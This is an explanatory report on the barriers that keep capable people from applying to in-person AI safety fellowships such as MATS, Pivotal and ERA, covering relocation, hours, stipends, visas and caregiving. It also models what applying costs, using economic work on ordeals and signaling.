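# Structural barriers to applying for in-person AI safety research programs

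## In-person AI safety research programs and the people who never apply

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The field is young and still small. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on these risks in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. Newcomers usually enter AI safety research through a program in which they spend a fixed period, typically two to six months, on a research project under someone more experienced.

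The organisers of an in-person program expect participants to work at a given site. A fellow (some programs say scholar or participant) is someone with a place on the program, and a mentor is the experienced researcher who supervises the fellow's project. Many programs pay fellows a stipend to live on, usually without the protections of employment. MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, for example, tells fellows to regard the money as a private grant from a nonprofit to an individual.

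MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is among the best known of these programs. It grew from 31 fellows and 7 mentors in its first full-scale cohort (MATS, *Summer 2022*) to 120 fellows and 100 mentors in its largest so far (MATS, *Summer 2026*). The cohort that has just finished ran for ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4 (MATS, *Autumn 2026*), and MATS has announced that the next will run for twelve, from January 19 to April 10, 2027. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring, puts the number of fellows finishing research programs across the field in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500.

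The programs provide references as well as training. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that employers trust direct experience of working with a candidate, or the word of a colleague they know, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. In a program, an established researcher watches a newcomer work for several months and can then vouch for them. Someone who cannot attend misses both the training and the reference, and the reference may be harder to get elsewhere.

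### From application to final project

The application process for the MATS cohort starting in January 2027 is typical. Applications closed on September 6, 2026. According to MATS, the general form asks for the applicant's background, short written answers and two referees. Those who pass go through central evaluations in September, which for the largest track include standardised assessments of research judgement and coding. They then apply to "streams", each a research agenda led by one or more mentors. In October and early November, the mentors read these applications, often hold interviews and set work tests (tasks that imitate the work of the program), and rank the applicants they would like to supervise. A matching process combines their rankings with the applicants' own, and offers go out in the first half of November.

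That gives a successful applicant roughly nine to eleven weeks before the start date to leave a job and, often, a home. The South African fellow who wrote *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* learned around mid-November that an earlier MATS cohort had accepted him. He resigned the following Monday and told his landlady he would move out in six weeks.

The fellow spends the first weeks of the program settling on a project with the mentor. The two meet for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. A research manager on staff also checks in regularly to help with planning and stalled work. Fellows write a research plan about halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end. Pivotal Research (2026) runs a similar but smaller program in London, where about 25 fellows spend nine weeks and most produce a paper or a policy brief.

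Fellows often continue after the closing symposium. Both organisations fund extensions for strong projects, lasting up to six months at Pivotal and six to twelve at MATS. MATS (2026) estimated that about 60% of all the time fellows spend with it falls in the extension. MATS lets some fellows do that part remotely, but a person considering "three months in Berkeley" may still be deciding whether to spend a year or more away from their previous career.

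### Why Berkeley and London

A hub is a city where AI safety organisations and programs cluster. The main hubs are Berkeley, neighbouring San Francisco, and London. Programs are held where the mentors work. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that takes MATS fellows, seats them in its Berkeley offices. Constellation, a research centre in the same city, hosts several programs of its own. It does not allow remote participation in its *Visiting Fellowship* because it considers working beside more than 100 researchers one of the main benefits.

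The case for London rests on similar facts. In an early funding bid, the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office that houses several of the programs, described London as the only city outside the San Francisco Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices, with government close by. It also argued that London had many capable researchers and engineers who could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners or family. The London hub therefore exists partly because of the barriers to working in the Bay Area, though it helps someone in Manchester much more than someone in Nairobi.

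MATS's main argument for attending in person is daily contact with the rest of the cohort and with other people in the field. Its fellows share an office, meals and housing. Mentorship is a weaker reason to attend in person, because an hour a week of supervision could happen by video call, and in some streams it does.

### Where people drop out

A capable person may not end up in one of these programs because they never hear of it, decide not to apply, are rejected, or decline an offer. These problems need largely different remedies. Better publicity will not help a woman who already knows about the program but cannot leave her father, and a more accurate work test can only help people who apply.

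This section covers people who decide not to apply and those who decline offers for the same reasons. A parent who cannot be away for twelve weeks, for example, may realize this before filling in the form or only after receiving an offer. In a staged application, some people fall between these two cases because they submit the first form but don't complete the later tasks. Never hearing of the program is a separate problem, and possibly a large one for older candidates. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that a grant can pay for a career change but cannot prompt one, and that the field can hardly wait for established professionals to discover it by chance.

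A structural barrier is a feature of a program or its application that keeps people out because of their circumstances rather than their ability. The most obvious is relocation, since fellows have to live for months near an office that may be on another continent. Full-time hours force anyone with a job to resign or negotiate leave. The stipend may be well below a mid-career salary, and some programs pay none; Constellation's Visiting Fellowship covers housing but provides no stipend. Foreign applicants may need a visa, and support can vary between sites of the same program. MATS arranges visas for Berkeley but offers no visa support for London. People who look after children or ageing parents may be unable to leave them for a season or bring them along.

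Working remotely, where a mentor allows it, spares participants the move but may mean working across time zones. In January, 10 a.m. in Berkeley is 11:30 p.m. in Delhi. The application also takes time. MATS advises people to set aside a few hours for the first form, and those who reach the coding assessment spend another three to five hours on it, before any tests set by individual mentors. Finding an evening for this unpaid work is harder for someone with a job and a toddler than for a student.

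Writers on the subject mostly have three groups in mind: mid-career applicants (people with roughly ten or more years of work behind them, often in another field), people who live far from the hubs, and people with little money. One person can belong to all three. *On-ramps for mid-career, non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety* is an essay by someone who came to the field after fifteen years in Russian-language media and found programs designed for people who were young, academic, English-speaking and free to move. Its central claim is that the barriers interlock, so paying the airfare of someone who also has a mortgage, a foreign degree and no contacts in the field does not free that person to come. The essay acknowledges that it describes one person's experience. If the claim is right, though, a program that removes a single barrier and sees no change in its applicants has not shown that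 the barrier was harmless.

### The missing record

Programs know a lot about their applicants but almost nothing about the people who never apply. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the summer 2026 cohort from 2,203 applications to 126 offers and a waiting list. It doesn't count people who considered applying but didn't, such as an engineer who found that the dates conflicted with the school calendar. The number of people who could have applied might be 3,000 or 30,000. The table also doesn't separate people who accepted their offers from those who declined.

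The makeup of an applicant pool does not show why people are missing from it. If a program finds few applicants over forty, perhaps few people of that age care about AI safety, perhaps many care but have never heard of the program, or perhaps many have heard of it but cannot go. People also decide for themselves whether to apply, which economists call self-selection, and some of this is healthy. MATS considers it good when some very capable people conclude that the program is not for them, for instance because they want a structured curriculum. Others don't apply because they think the odds are hopeless. In *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, Pivotal acknowledges that low acceptance rates can be demotivating and offers a calculator to help people decide. Neither group has met a structural barrier, but a count of people who didn't apply would include both groups along with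 those who have.

Surveys of fellows have a related problem. MATS fellows rated one recent cohort 9.4 out of 10 on average, but all of them had found the terms workable enough to come. Comparisons between cohorts are also hard to interpret. For summer 2026, MATS shortened its application and moved to central review while public interest in AI was rising, so a change in the applicant pool could have several causes. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* notes a version of this problem, which is that later outcomes depend partly on who applies as well as on how MATS selects.

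Interviews get closer to the people who never apply, but they reach people who have at least started trying to enter the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* interviewed 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter it, most of them found through an earlier article by the interviewers. Seven felt that continuing was no longer sustainable. Someone who looked at the field once, worked out the cost and went back to their job would be unlikely to see the article, let alone respond to it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people who never get involved are hard to survey. It guesses that few people give up on AI safety after one bad impression, which may well be true but doesn't account for rent or visas.

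### Whether more applicants would help

The people most likely to face these barriers overlap with the people employers say they cannot find. Teichman's interviewees described a shortage of senior researchers able to supervise others, but not of talented juniors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds research managers and senior operations staff to the list. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers most want people who can lead work independently from the start. As these organisations use more AI, somebody has to oversee the work that staff delegate to it, and 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls for more mid-career professionals for this reason.

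Easier terms would do most for the shortage of senior researchers and research managers, and rather less for other shortages. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, lists chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know the field as the hardest to hire, and adds that one to three years of relevant experience is often enough outside technical research. Research programs are also not an obvious source of chiefs of staff. 80,000 Hours quotes an estimate that programs will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only around 300 fellows of any other kind.

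One objection to encouraging more people to apply is that places are few and programs already reject nearly everyone. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to internal figures in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, and Pivotal typically accepts about 3%. With more applicants, more hours would go into unsuccessful applications, and reviewers would have less time to read each one. The number of fellows would not rise, because the number of mentors limits it. The gain from one more strong applicant is only the difference between that person and whoever they displace, which may be small, since in summer 2026 MATS had 63 people on its waiting list whom mentors had thought good enough to rank.

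The objection is strong if the people who don't apply resemble current applicants, but weaker if they have something current applicants lack, such as ten years of running teams. It also assumes that programs fill their places. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, drawing on its author's then unpublished research, reports that many programs accept fewer fellows than they have room for. The review suggests that a few governance programs had too few applicants who met the basic requirements.

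Some people doubt that the barriers are a fault. A commenter on *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argued that asking professionals to give something up filters for those who are really committed, and that the field underrates such filters. But the commenter acknowledged that family obligations would stop some people however committed they were.

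## How costs and constraints decide who applies

Someone thinking about an in-person program has to work out whether they could go at all and, if so, whether applying is worth the effort. A simple model treats these as separate conditions. A person applies if taking part is feasible for them and if

p(V − F) > c

where p is their chance of an offer, V is the value of a place to them, F is the cost of taking part and c is the application cost. V covers the stipend, the training and contacts, and whatever good the person thinks their work would do. F is mostly opportunity cost, meaning what they give up by attending, such as pay, job security and time with dependants. They gain V and pay F only if they get in, but they pay c either way.

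Feasibility needs its own condition because someone who can't get a visa or a carer for their father can't attend, however high V is. Money is harder to classify because a pay cut is an ordinary cost to a person with savings, but a person without savings may be unable to pay the rent in the second month, even if the program would repay them many times over during their career. Pivotal's calculator uses a similar formula, and *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* warns that the calculator treats every pound as equal, so it doesn't distinguish between these two people.

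### What a place has to be worth

In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 5.7% of its applicants. One applicant to an earlier cohort spent 22 hours on the process, according to *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025). For someone who values an hour at $30, that time is worth $660. With a 5.7% chance of an offer, V − F has to exceed about $11,600 ($660 / 0.057) for applying to make sense. For someone who values an hour at $90, it has to exceed about $34,700.

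The price of an hour also affects F. Twelve weeks of full-time work is 480 hours, so unpaid leave costs the first person $14,400 and the second $43,200. MATS offers a $19,200 stipend and covers housing, food and travel. Counting only the stipend, the first person is $4,800 ahead and needs the place to be worth about $6,800 beyond the money. The second is $24,000 behind and needs it to be worth about $58,700.

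Pivotal's post compares two fictional applicants. An undergraduate has a 2% chance of a place, values their time at £20 an hour and would give up £3,000 of part-time earnings. An early-career professional has a 10% chance, values their time at £60 an hour and would give up £16,000. With Pivotal's other assumptions, a four-hour application is worth about £180 to the undergraduate, while a three-hour application loses the professional about £20. The professional is therefore better off not applying, despite being five times as likely to get in. If they can finish the application in two hours, the result becomes slightly positive.

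A commenter on that post objected that the calculator is too favorable to applying, because many people would otherwise spend the time on a different application with better odds. Pivotal replied that the fellowship takes over 100 times as many hours as the application, so what people would otherwise do with those months matters far more. That is fair for a form that takes two to four hours, but less so for a 22-hour application, because people give up the months only if they get in. At a 5.7% acceptance rate, 480 hours of participation come to an expected 27 hours per applicant, not much more than the 22 hours spent applying.

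The acceptance rate is only a starting point for estimating p, an applicant's own chance of acceptance. The same commenter suspected that a few applicants have a good chance and most have almost none, which would make the average misleading for nearly everyone. Pivotal agrees that people have private information about their own ability, but worries that some very capable people underrate themselves. For applicants who still use the acceptance rate, the fall from 33% to 4.3% at MATS raised the amount a place must be worth to justify a 22-hour application, with time valued at $30 an hour, from $2,000 to about $15,300.

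### Applications in stages

These sums assume that everyone completes every task. In a staged application, later tasks fall only on those who advance, so the expected cost is lower. The 22 hours comprised 4 on the general form, 2 on a coding test, 13 on questions from individual streams and 3 on a work test. Suppose applicants had faced those tasks in that order in summer 2026, when 90.4% passed the first stage, 36.5% went on to apply to streams and 23.6% received further interest from at least one stream. The expected time would be

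4 + (0.904 × 2) + (0.365 × 13) + (0.236 × 3) ≈ 11.3 hours

which cuts the two thresholds roughly in half, to $5,900 and $17,800. The tasks and the pass rates come from different cohorts, so this is only an illustration.

Most of the time saved comes from putting the long task late. The applicant who recorded the 22 hours answered the stream questions before taking the coding test. If everyone used that order, the expected time would be 19.5 hours. Across the 2,203 people who applied that summer, the difference is about 18,000 hours of unpaid work.

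Applying in stages also lets people reconsider once they know more. Of the 804 people who reached the stream applications in summer 2026, 15.7% received an offer. For someone at that point who values their time at $30 an hour, continuing is worthwhile if V − F is at least about $2,900.

An early stage saves little time, however, if nearly everyone passes it. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), by a fellow in the autumn 2026 cohort, estimates that a typical successful applicant would need about 24 hours: 2 for the first form, 4 for tests, 12 for stream answers and 6 to prepare for interviews. Applicants did the tests and stream answers in the same period, straight after the first form. If nine in ten people passed that form, as they did in the summer, the average applicant would spend over 16 hours before any interview, with only about a week for most of that work. Someone with a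 full-time job and small children may not have 16 free hours in a week, and so may be unable to apply by the deadline.

A short application process can make up for a low chance of an offer. ERA, another in-person fellowship, asked the same 2025 applicant for two hours on a form, half an hour on a recorded interview and an hour on a live one. The applicant guessed that 20% of people reached the recorded interview, 3% reached the live one and 1% received an offer. Those guesses give an expected time of just over two hours, so someone who values an hour at $30 needs V − F to exceed about $6,400. That is close to the $5,900 in the staged MATS example, although the chance of an offer is nearly six times lower.

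### Barriers that fall on the same people

The editor from Russian-language media who argued that barriers interlock was making a claim about how barriers are distributed among people. If 100 people would like to take part, and relocation, full-time hours and low pay would each be enough to stop 50 of them, the effect of removing one barrier depends on whether the same 50 people face all three.

| Barriers removed | Able to apply if the same 50 people face all three | Able to apply if each barrier falls independently on half |
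|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 12.5 |
| One | 50 | 25 |
| Two | 50 | 50 |
| All three | 100 | 100 |

Removing a barrier makes applying possible only for people who face no other barrier. Suppose there are 100 potential applicants and three barriers, each of which stops half of them. If the same 50 people face all three, removing one or two barriers allows nobody new to apply. If the barriers are independent, 12.5 people can apply on average, and removing any one barrier doubles that to 25.

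A survey that asked separately about relocation, hours and pay would get the same answers in both cases, because half the people would name each barrier. To tell the cases apart, the survey would have to count how many people name each combination of barriers. If a program removed the barriers one after another in the independent case, the first change would bring in 12.5 people, the second 25 and the third 50. The program might conclude that the last change was four times as effective as the first, although the three barriers are equally common.

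Ordinary costs can combine to deter an applicant in the same way, even when none is prohibitive alone. Suppose a place is worth $20,000 to a woman who would lose $15,000 in pay and spend $10,000 on childcare and $5,000 on rent for the home she leaves behind. V − F is then −$10,000. If the program pays for childcare, she breaks even and still has no reason to apply. If it also pays the rent, V − F rises to $5,000, but a 5.7% chance of a place would justify only nine and a half hours of work at $30 an hour, so the 22-hour application would still put her off.

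### When a burden sorts people well

Economists have also studied burdens that do some good by sorting people. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, considered how a government can direct aid to those who need it most when it cannot observe need. One method is an ordeal, a burden people must bear to qualify that benefits nobody directly. In their example, a payment is worth 100 units of wellbeing to one person and 10 to another. If claiming it takes 11 units from each of them, the first gains 89 and claims it, while the second would lose 1 and does not.

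The example works because the ordeal is equally burdensome for both people. If a third person also valued the payment at 100 but had to give up 120 to claim it, perhaps because she could not leave a sick relative, the ordeal would deter her as well as the person who hardly wanted the payment. Nichols and Zeckhauser wrote that ordeals sort people better when they are less burdensome for those who benefit more, and that restrictions must burden the wrong people substantially more than the right ones. They also accepted that any workable restriction will exclude some of the people it should help.

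In one of their illustrations, requiring welfare recipients to do menial work for low wages deters people who could earn more elsewhere but is little burden to those with few alternatives. That is useful if the aim is to find the latter. A low stipend deters the same people from a research program, but the illustration fits such programs rather badly because some of those deterred may be the experienced managers and researchers whom employers say they can't find.

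*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot see how productive applicants are but can see their education. The weaker applicants are worth a wage of 1, and the stronger ones, who are twice as productive, are worth 2. An amount y of education costs the weaker group y and the stronger group y/2, partly because it takes the stronger group less effort. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least some level y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The weaker group will not get that much education if y* is above 1, because it would cost more than the extra pay. The stronger group will get it as long as y* is below 2. If y* is between 1 and 2, education therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though they learn nothing from it in this model.

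The result depends on the signal costing less for more capable people. If children or a second job raised some capable applicants' costs to the weaker group's level, they would make the same choice as that group, and the employer could not tell them apart. Raising y* from 1.1 to 1.9 would not improve the sorting and would only raise the stronger group's costs from 0.55 to 0.95. Spence also showed that a requirement can persist even when everyone meets it and it conveys no information, because anyone who skipped it would lose out.

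Coding tests at MATS may have been partly such a requirement. Across three cohorts, MATS (2026) found that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. The comparison leaves out rejected applicants, some of whom had low scores, so it doesn't show that the test would be useless for the whole pool. But the finding gives little reason to reject someone over a slightly lower score, and MATS (2026) recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

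Spence also raised the possibility that an employer's beliefs could drive a group out of the market, so that the employer never sees evidence against those beliefs. If a program's staff assume that people in their forties won't commit, and set terms that keep them away, the staff won't meet the people who would have proved them wrong.

### Motivation or spare time?

The two theories lead to a condition for judging a long application. Let h be the hours it takes and w the value of an hour to the applicant. The decision rule becomes

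(V − F) / w > h / p

A longer application favours people for whom V − F is high relative to the value they place on an hour of their time. Some have a high ratio because they badly want the place, and others because they put a low value on their time. Suppose V − F is $60,000 for an engineer who values an hour at $90, and $30,000 for a recent graduate who values an hour at $30. At a 5.7% chance of success, the engineer would spend up to 38 hours applying and the graduate up to 57. A 45-hour application would therefore deter the engineer but not the graduate, even though V − F is twice as high for the engineer.

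A burden therefore improves the applicant pool only if the people it deters are less suitable, on average, than those who still apply. This is likely when people differ widely in motivation but would give up similar amounts of time and pay, and unlikely when their circumstances differ more than their motivation. The burden makes the pool worse when the most suitable people would also give up the most to apply.

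*Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) analyses the same ratio for goods that people queue for. If the authority knows little about how willingness to wait relates to the burden of waiting, the best policy can be a lottery with no queue. Research programs have better options than a lottery because they can read applicants' work, so a second requirement becomes important. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) derives it for governments that can use ordeals alongside income tax. An ordeal has to sort people in the right direction and also make the income tax work better. By analogy, an extra essay needs to improve on what reviewers could already learn from a CV, a reference and a short test.

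Financial burdens and time burdens also push out different people. *Equitable screening* (2024) models payments as a greater burden on the poor and waiting as a greater burden on the rich. A program that combines a low stipend with a long application could lose both people who can't afford to attend and people whose time is too valuable to spend on applying. The assumption about time is a simplification, since a poorly paid nurse with two children may have less time to spare than a well-paid consultant.

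A small application cost can sort people well without much of this damage. *Self-Targeting*, a study of an aid program in Indonesia, explains that people who expect to fail the final check don't bother to apply. The formula gives the same result. For a two-hour form at $30 an hour, someone with a 15% chance of acceptance needs V − F to be above $400, while someone with a 0.1% chance needs it to be above $60,000. But people have to judge their own chances, so capable people who think they have no chance will stay away too.

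Making applications too easy to write also carries a risk. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied the marketplace Freelancer.com, where employers valued carefully tailored applications until language models made them easy to write. In the paper's simulation, when employers can learn nothing from written applications, they hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52% on a large online labour platform after an AI writing tool was introduced, and that employers relied more on work histories. If research programs did the same, people changing careers could be at a disadvantage, because their work histories are in other fields.

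This argument supports keeping some demanding task but gives little reason to keep long essays. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) concludes that written reports become less useful to the selector as applicants differ more in their ability to manipulate the reports. It proposes admitting people with strong observable records directly and offering everyone else an optional written route. A program that did this could spare an experienced engineer a dozen hours of essay writing while giving an unknown student a way to stand out.

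### Commitment filters

The commenter who called commitment filters underrated was also reluctant to remove every friction. He cited Chesterton's fence, the principle that people should not take down a barrier until they understand why someone put it up. He also doubted that organisers could tell in advance which professionals shared the field's values. In a separate discussion of people struggling to enter the field, another commenter wondered whether it is partly appropriate to select for people who can live with uncertainty, since AI safety depends on a fairly small pool of donors.

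The model supports part of this argument. Commitment raises V, so committed people will tolerate greater burdens. Someone for whom V − F is $100,000 should be willing to spend up to 63 hours on an application for a 5.7% chance of a place, even if they value their time at $90 an hour. If a 22-hour application deters such a person, they probably underrate their chances or don't have the time. Most of the other people it deters will want the place less.

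But the commenter's exception for family obligations covers people who fail the feasibility condition, for whom raising V makes no difference. The exception is hard to limit to families, because a single man who would miss his rent or a woman who cannot get a visa in time is in the same position. Once the exception covers everyone who cannot go, the filter provides evidence of commitment only among people who can.

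The former editor who described interlocking barriers also gives the main reply to the commitment argument. The editor argues that anyone who can spend six months studying, networking and volunteering without much income is subsidized by savings, family, a partner's pay or unusually light obligations. The editor objects only to treating this subsidy as neutral.

Low pay can raise the share of applicants who are committed while also excluding many committed people. Suppose 100 people could do the work well, half of them are committed, and half of each group can afford three months on low pay. If the low pay deters everyone who is uncommitted, 25 people apply and all of them are committed, compared with 50% if everyone applied. But half of the committed people are missing. Now suppose half of the uncommitted people who can afford it apply anyway, perhaps because they want to spend three months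 in Berkeley between degrees. The pool grows to 37.5, and two-thirds of it is committed. Of the people who don't apply, 40% are committed.

Accepting low pay is evidence of commitment, but declining it is only weak evidence of indifference. Accepting can still show commitment when savings subsidize it, because some people built up those savings over years of preparing to change careers.

The writer who proposed recruiting mid-career professionals answered the commenter differently, arguing that changing careers is a big decision even with help, so people who don't care about the field will mostly decline. This fits the model as long as help reduces F without eliminating it. If a program cuts the cost of attending from $40,000 to $20,000, an applicant still has to want the place enough to give up $20,000. The argument is weaker for students, who may give up very little even without help.

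Programs can also look for evidence of commitment and ability that doesn't depend on what applicants can afford. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) models colleges choosing whether to keep a test that is informative but that some applicants cannot take. Either choice can be better, depending on how much the test reveals and how many people it excludes. A third option in the paper is to make the test easier to take, which research programs could do by paying applicants for their time. The former editor suggests small paid projects with a definite output, which let an organisation judge the work itself. If a program paid $30 an hour for a three-hour work test, someone who values an hour at $30 would lose nothing by taking it, and someone who values an hour at $90 would lose $180. Reviewers would learn as much about both as they do now.

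## What program rules require: place, hours, visas and family

Whether someone can take part in a program depends largely on terms that organisers publish in advance. Four programs start within nine days of each other in January 2027. LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research), where teams of three or four write a paper over 13 weeks, begins on January 11. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gives the terms of its London fellowship, which begins on January 18, in *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. ERA's *About the Fellowship* describes a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, England, that begins the same day, and MATS begins on January 19. All four have closed to applications. A teacher who cannot leave in the middle of the school year could not attend any of them.

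Other programs run at other times of year. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* describes a program in Berkeley from September 2026 to February 2027. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) announced a nine-week fellowship in London starting June 29. ARENA, a machine-learning course that prepares people for research programs, ran in London from October 5 to November 6. CBAI (the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative) held its spring fellowship in Harvard Square from February 2 to April 10.

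The terms for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley are less certain because they come from *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, an AI-written notice on a listings board. The notice lists a choice between in-person and remote work, which CHAI also offered in its own call in 2023.

| Program | Site and length | Hours | Remote participation | Visa help | Partners and children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
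| MATS, winter 2027 | Berkeley or London, 12 weeks | 40 a week; 20 for some exceptionally strong candidates | Case by case, mainly up to the mentor | J-1 for Berkeley, none for London | Family obligations can support a remote request |
| Constellation's Astra, 2026–27 | Berkeley, or London for UK-based fellows, 6 months | Full-time | Rare cases | J-1, or work permission for foreign students | Not mentioned |
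| Constellation's Visiting Fellowship | Berkeley, 3–6 months | Fellows set their own; about 3 days a week on site | No | Guidance | Not mentioned |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | London, 13 weeks | Full-time | None stated | Support for an exchange visa | Not mentioned |
| Pivotal Research, 2026 | London, 9 weeks | Full-time | Exceptional circumstances | Guidance and some financial help (2024) | Not mentioned |
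| ERA, winter 2027 | Cambridge, England, 10 weeks | Full-time | Unlikely, but open to discussion after an offer | Sponsorship | Not mentioned |
| GovAI, winter 2027 | London, 12 weeks | Full-time; adjustments for some senior candidates | None stated | Three-month work visa | Not mentioned |
| ARENA, autumn 2026 | London, 4–5 weeks | Full attendance; first week optional | None stated | Visa costs paid | Not mentioned |
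| CBAI, spring 2026 | Cambridge, Massachusetts, 10 weeks | Full-time | None stated | None; applicants need a work permit | Not mentioned |
| *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities* | Berkeley, 12–16 weeks | Not stated | Allowed, at lower pay | None stated, but open to foreigners | Not mentioned |

### Place and hours

MATS is the only one of these programs that defines full-time in hours, at 40 per week. It may reduce this to 20 for exceptionally strong candidates with major responsibilities elsewhere, but it still expects them to attend core activities and most events. It may also let people with urgent prior commitments arrive late or leave early.

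The reduction to twenty hours a week suits students and people whose employers will let them work part-time. But part-time fellows without permission to work remotely still have to live near the office, so they cannot look after a parent in Denver or keep a clinic open in Leeds. The reduction is therefore most useful to people who already live near Berkeley or London.

Mentors mainly decide whether a fellow can work remotely. MATS reports that many are open to it, especially when family or other obligations make attendance difficult. This exception may help more people than the reduction in hours, because MATS does not reserve it for exceptional candidates. But a mentor's decision is likely to depend on how they work. MATS expects a typical fellow at the Alignment Research Center to spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. A mentor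 who supervises through a weekly call has less reason to refuse remote work. Someone who has to stay at home would benefit from finding out which mentors would agree before spending a dozen hours on stream applications.

ERA says professionals need to take leave from their jobs, and it will write a letter to support the request. The letter helps if the employer grants sabbaticals, but does little for contractors or people whose managers have already refused. GovAI tells senior professionals and academics that some of its terms may prevent them from participating. Candidates with exceptional profiles can send GovAI a CV and a short explanation of the changes they would need.

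Several of these exceptions depend on how strong the candidate is. MATS halves the hours for exceptionally strong candidates, GovAI adjusts terms for exceptional profiles, and ERA considers changes for outstanding candidates in special circumstances. A parent who needs different terms therefore has to be a better candidate than someone who can accept the standard ones. Programs have some reason to do this, because a mentor can supervise only a few people and a fellow who works half the hours may finish half as much. That reason is weaker for changes that cause a program little trouble, such as starting a week late.

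Some programs have eligibility rules that exclude most mid-career applicants, regardless of their skill. CBAI's summer program accepted undergraduates, graduate students, postdocs and recent graduates, according to *Summer Research Fellowship, AI Safety (Summer 2026)*. A job-board copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Research Engineer Intern* notice for autumn 2026 required applicants to be enrolled at a university.

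Constellation's Visiting Fellowship has the most flexible schedule in the table. Fellows choose their own hours, have no mandatory activities and come in about three days a week. They can also start late or leave early if they attend most of the program. But applicants should already be working full time on AI safety or something close to it, so this flexibility doesn't help a nurse or a lawyer hoping to enter the field.

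### The J-1 visa and part-time work

Most foreigners who come to Berkeley with MATS or Astra need a J-1, the US visa for exchange visitors. The US State Department's *Common Questions for Participants* describes the steps. A sponsor approved by the department issues a DS-2019, a form that names the activity the visitor is coming for. The visitor then applies for the visa at an embassy, where the wait for an interview varies by country. Once in the United States, a J-1 holder may do only the activity on the form, or another that the rules for their category allow and the sponsor approves. This makes it hard to keep a second job during the program.

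The activity also has to take place mostly in person. The State Department ended its pandemic exceptions to this rule on July 1, 2023. One sponsor, Stony Brook University, now lets researchers do up to 40% of their work remotely, or two days in five, if their department already has a remote-work policy and the university approves (*In-Person Requirements for J-1 Scholars*). Working from home two days a week could help a fellow with a small child in Berkeley, but fellows would still have to move there.

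MATS fellows who need a J-1 visa to come to the United States can work part-time only if they do so remotely or from the UK. MATS does not explain whether this limit comes from the visa category, the sponsor or its own policy.

When MATS makes an exception and offers a 20-hour week, some applicants need more approvals than others to use it. An American in Oakland would need only MATS's approval and could travel to the office by train. An applicant living in Berlin could not work part-time in Berkeley because she would need a J-1 visa. She could work from London if she found a lawful way to stay there, or from home if her mentor agreed. An applicant living in Pune would have the same two options, but she would need a visa even to visit Britain, and MATS does not help with that. She would need two or three approvals in all, and her part-time place would probably be remote.

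The conflict appears to be fairly new. In an earlier set of rules from 2025, MATS told foreign fellows to come on a B-1 business visitor visa or, if their country was in the US visa waiver program, on an online authorisation that took three days. Those rules also allowed a 20-hour week, without excluding foreigners. A German fellow who could previously use an online form now has to go through a sponsor, a DS-2019 and an embassy.

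The J-1 can allow a longer stay. The visa waiver allowed up to 90 days, barely longer than a 12-week program, and a B-1 visa allowed up to 180. A fellow who wins an extension can need longer than either, and a sponsor can extend a J-1 stay up to the maximum for its category. The new system may be better for someone who can work full time and wants to spend a year in Berkeley, but it is worse for someone who wanted three months at half time.

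A J-1 can also restrict fellows after the program, because some holders have to spend two years in their home country before they can get certain US work or family visas. According to the State Department, this applies if the US or the home country's government funds the exchange, or if the visitor's field is on a list of skills that the home country needs. A fellow who hopes to be hired in Berkeley may want to check the list before accepting, since the two-year requirement could delay the job.

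Foreign students already at American universities can get work permission another way, which is why CBAI asked applicants for an existing work permit. MIT's *Can international students partcipate in 6A?* describes the two usual forms of permission, Curricular Practical Training and Optional Practical Training. Students apply for both through their university. The curricular form lets them work off campus when the job is part of their course and related to their main subject. Because CBAI does not sponsor visas, at least for its summer program, it can take only foreigners who have permission from another source. A doctoral student in Lagos would therefore be ineligible, even if she were as able as a Nigerian student in Boston who qualified.

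Even this route can conflict with reduced hours. Astra accepts students on Curricular Practical Training only if the training is full-time and the university official who handles student visas approves it. Constellation also supports J-1 visas, so it is open to more people abroad than CBAI is.

Even with these arrangements, an applicant's nationality can prevent them from attending. A presidential proclamation of June 2025 suspended J-1 visas for citizens of 19 countries, including Iran, Sudan and Venezuela, with limited exceptions. A second proclamation, which took effect on January 1, 2026, added more countries, including Nigeria and Senegal. A program's offer to arrange a J-1 is of little use to applicants while their country is under suspension. The list has already changed once, so applicants need to check it before they apply and again before they resign from a job or other position.

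### Entering Britain

MATS tells people who have trouble getting a US visa that it can probably support them from London. Without UK visa support, this option works best for people who have the right to work in the UK, including British and Irish citizens.

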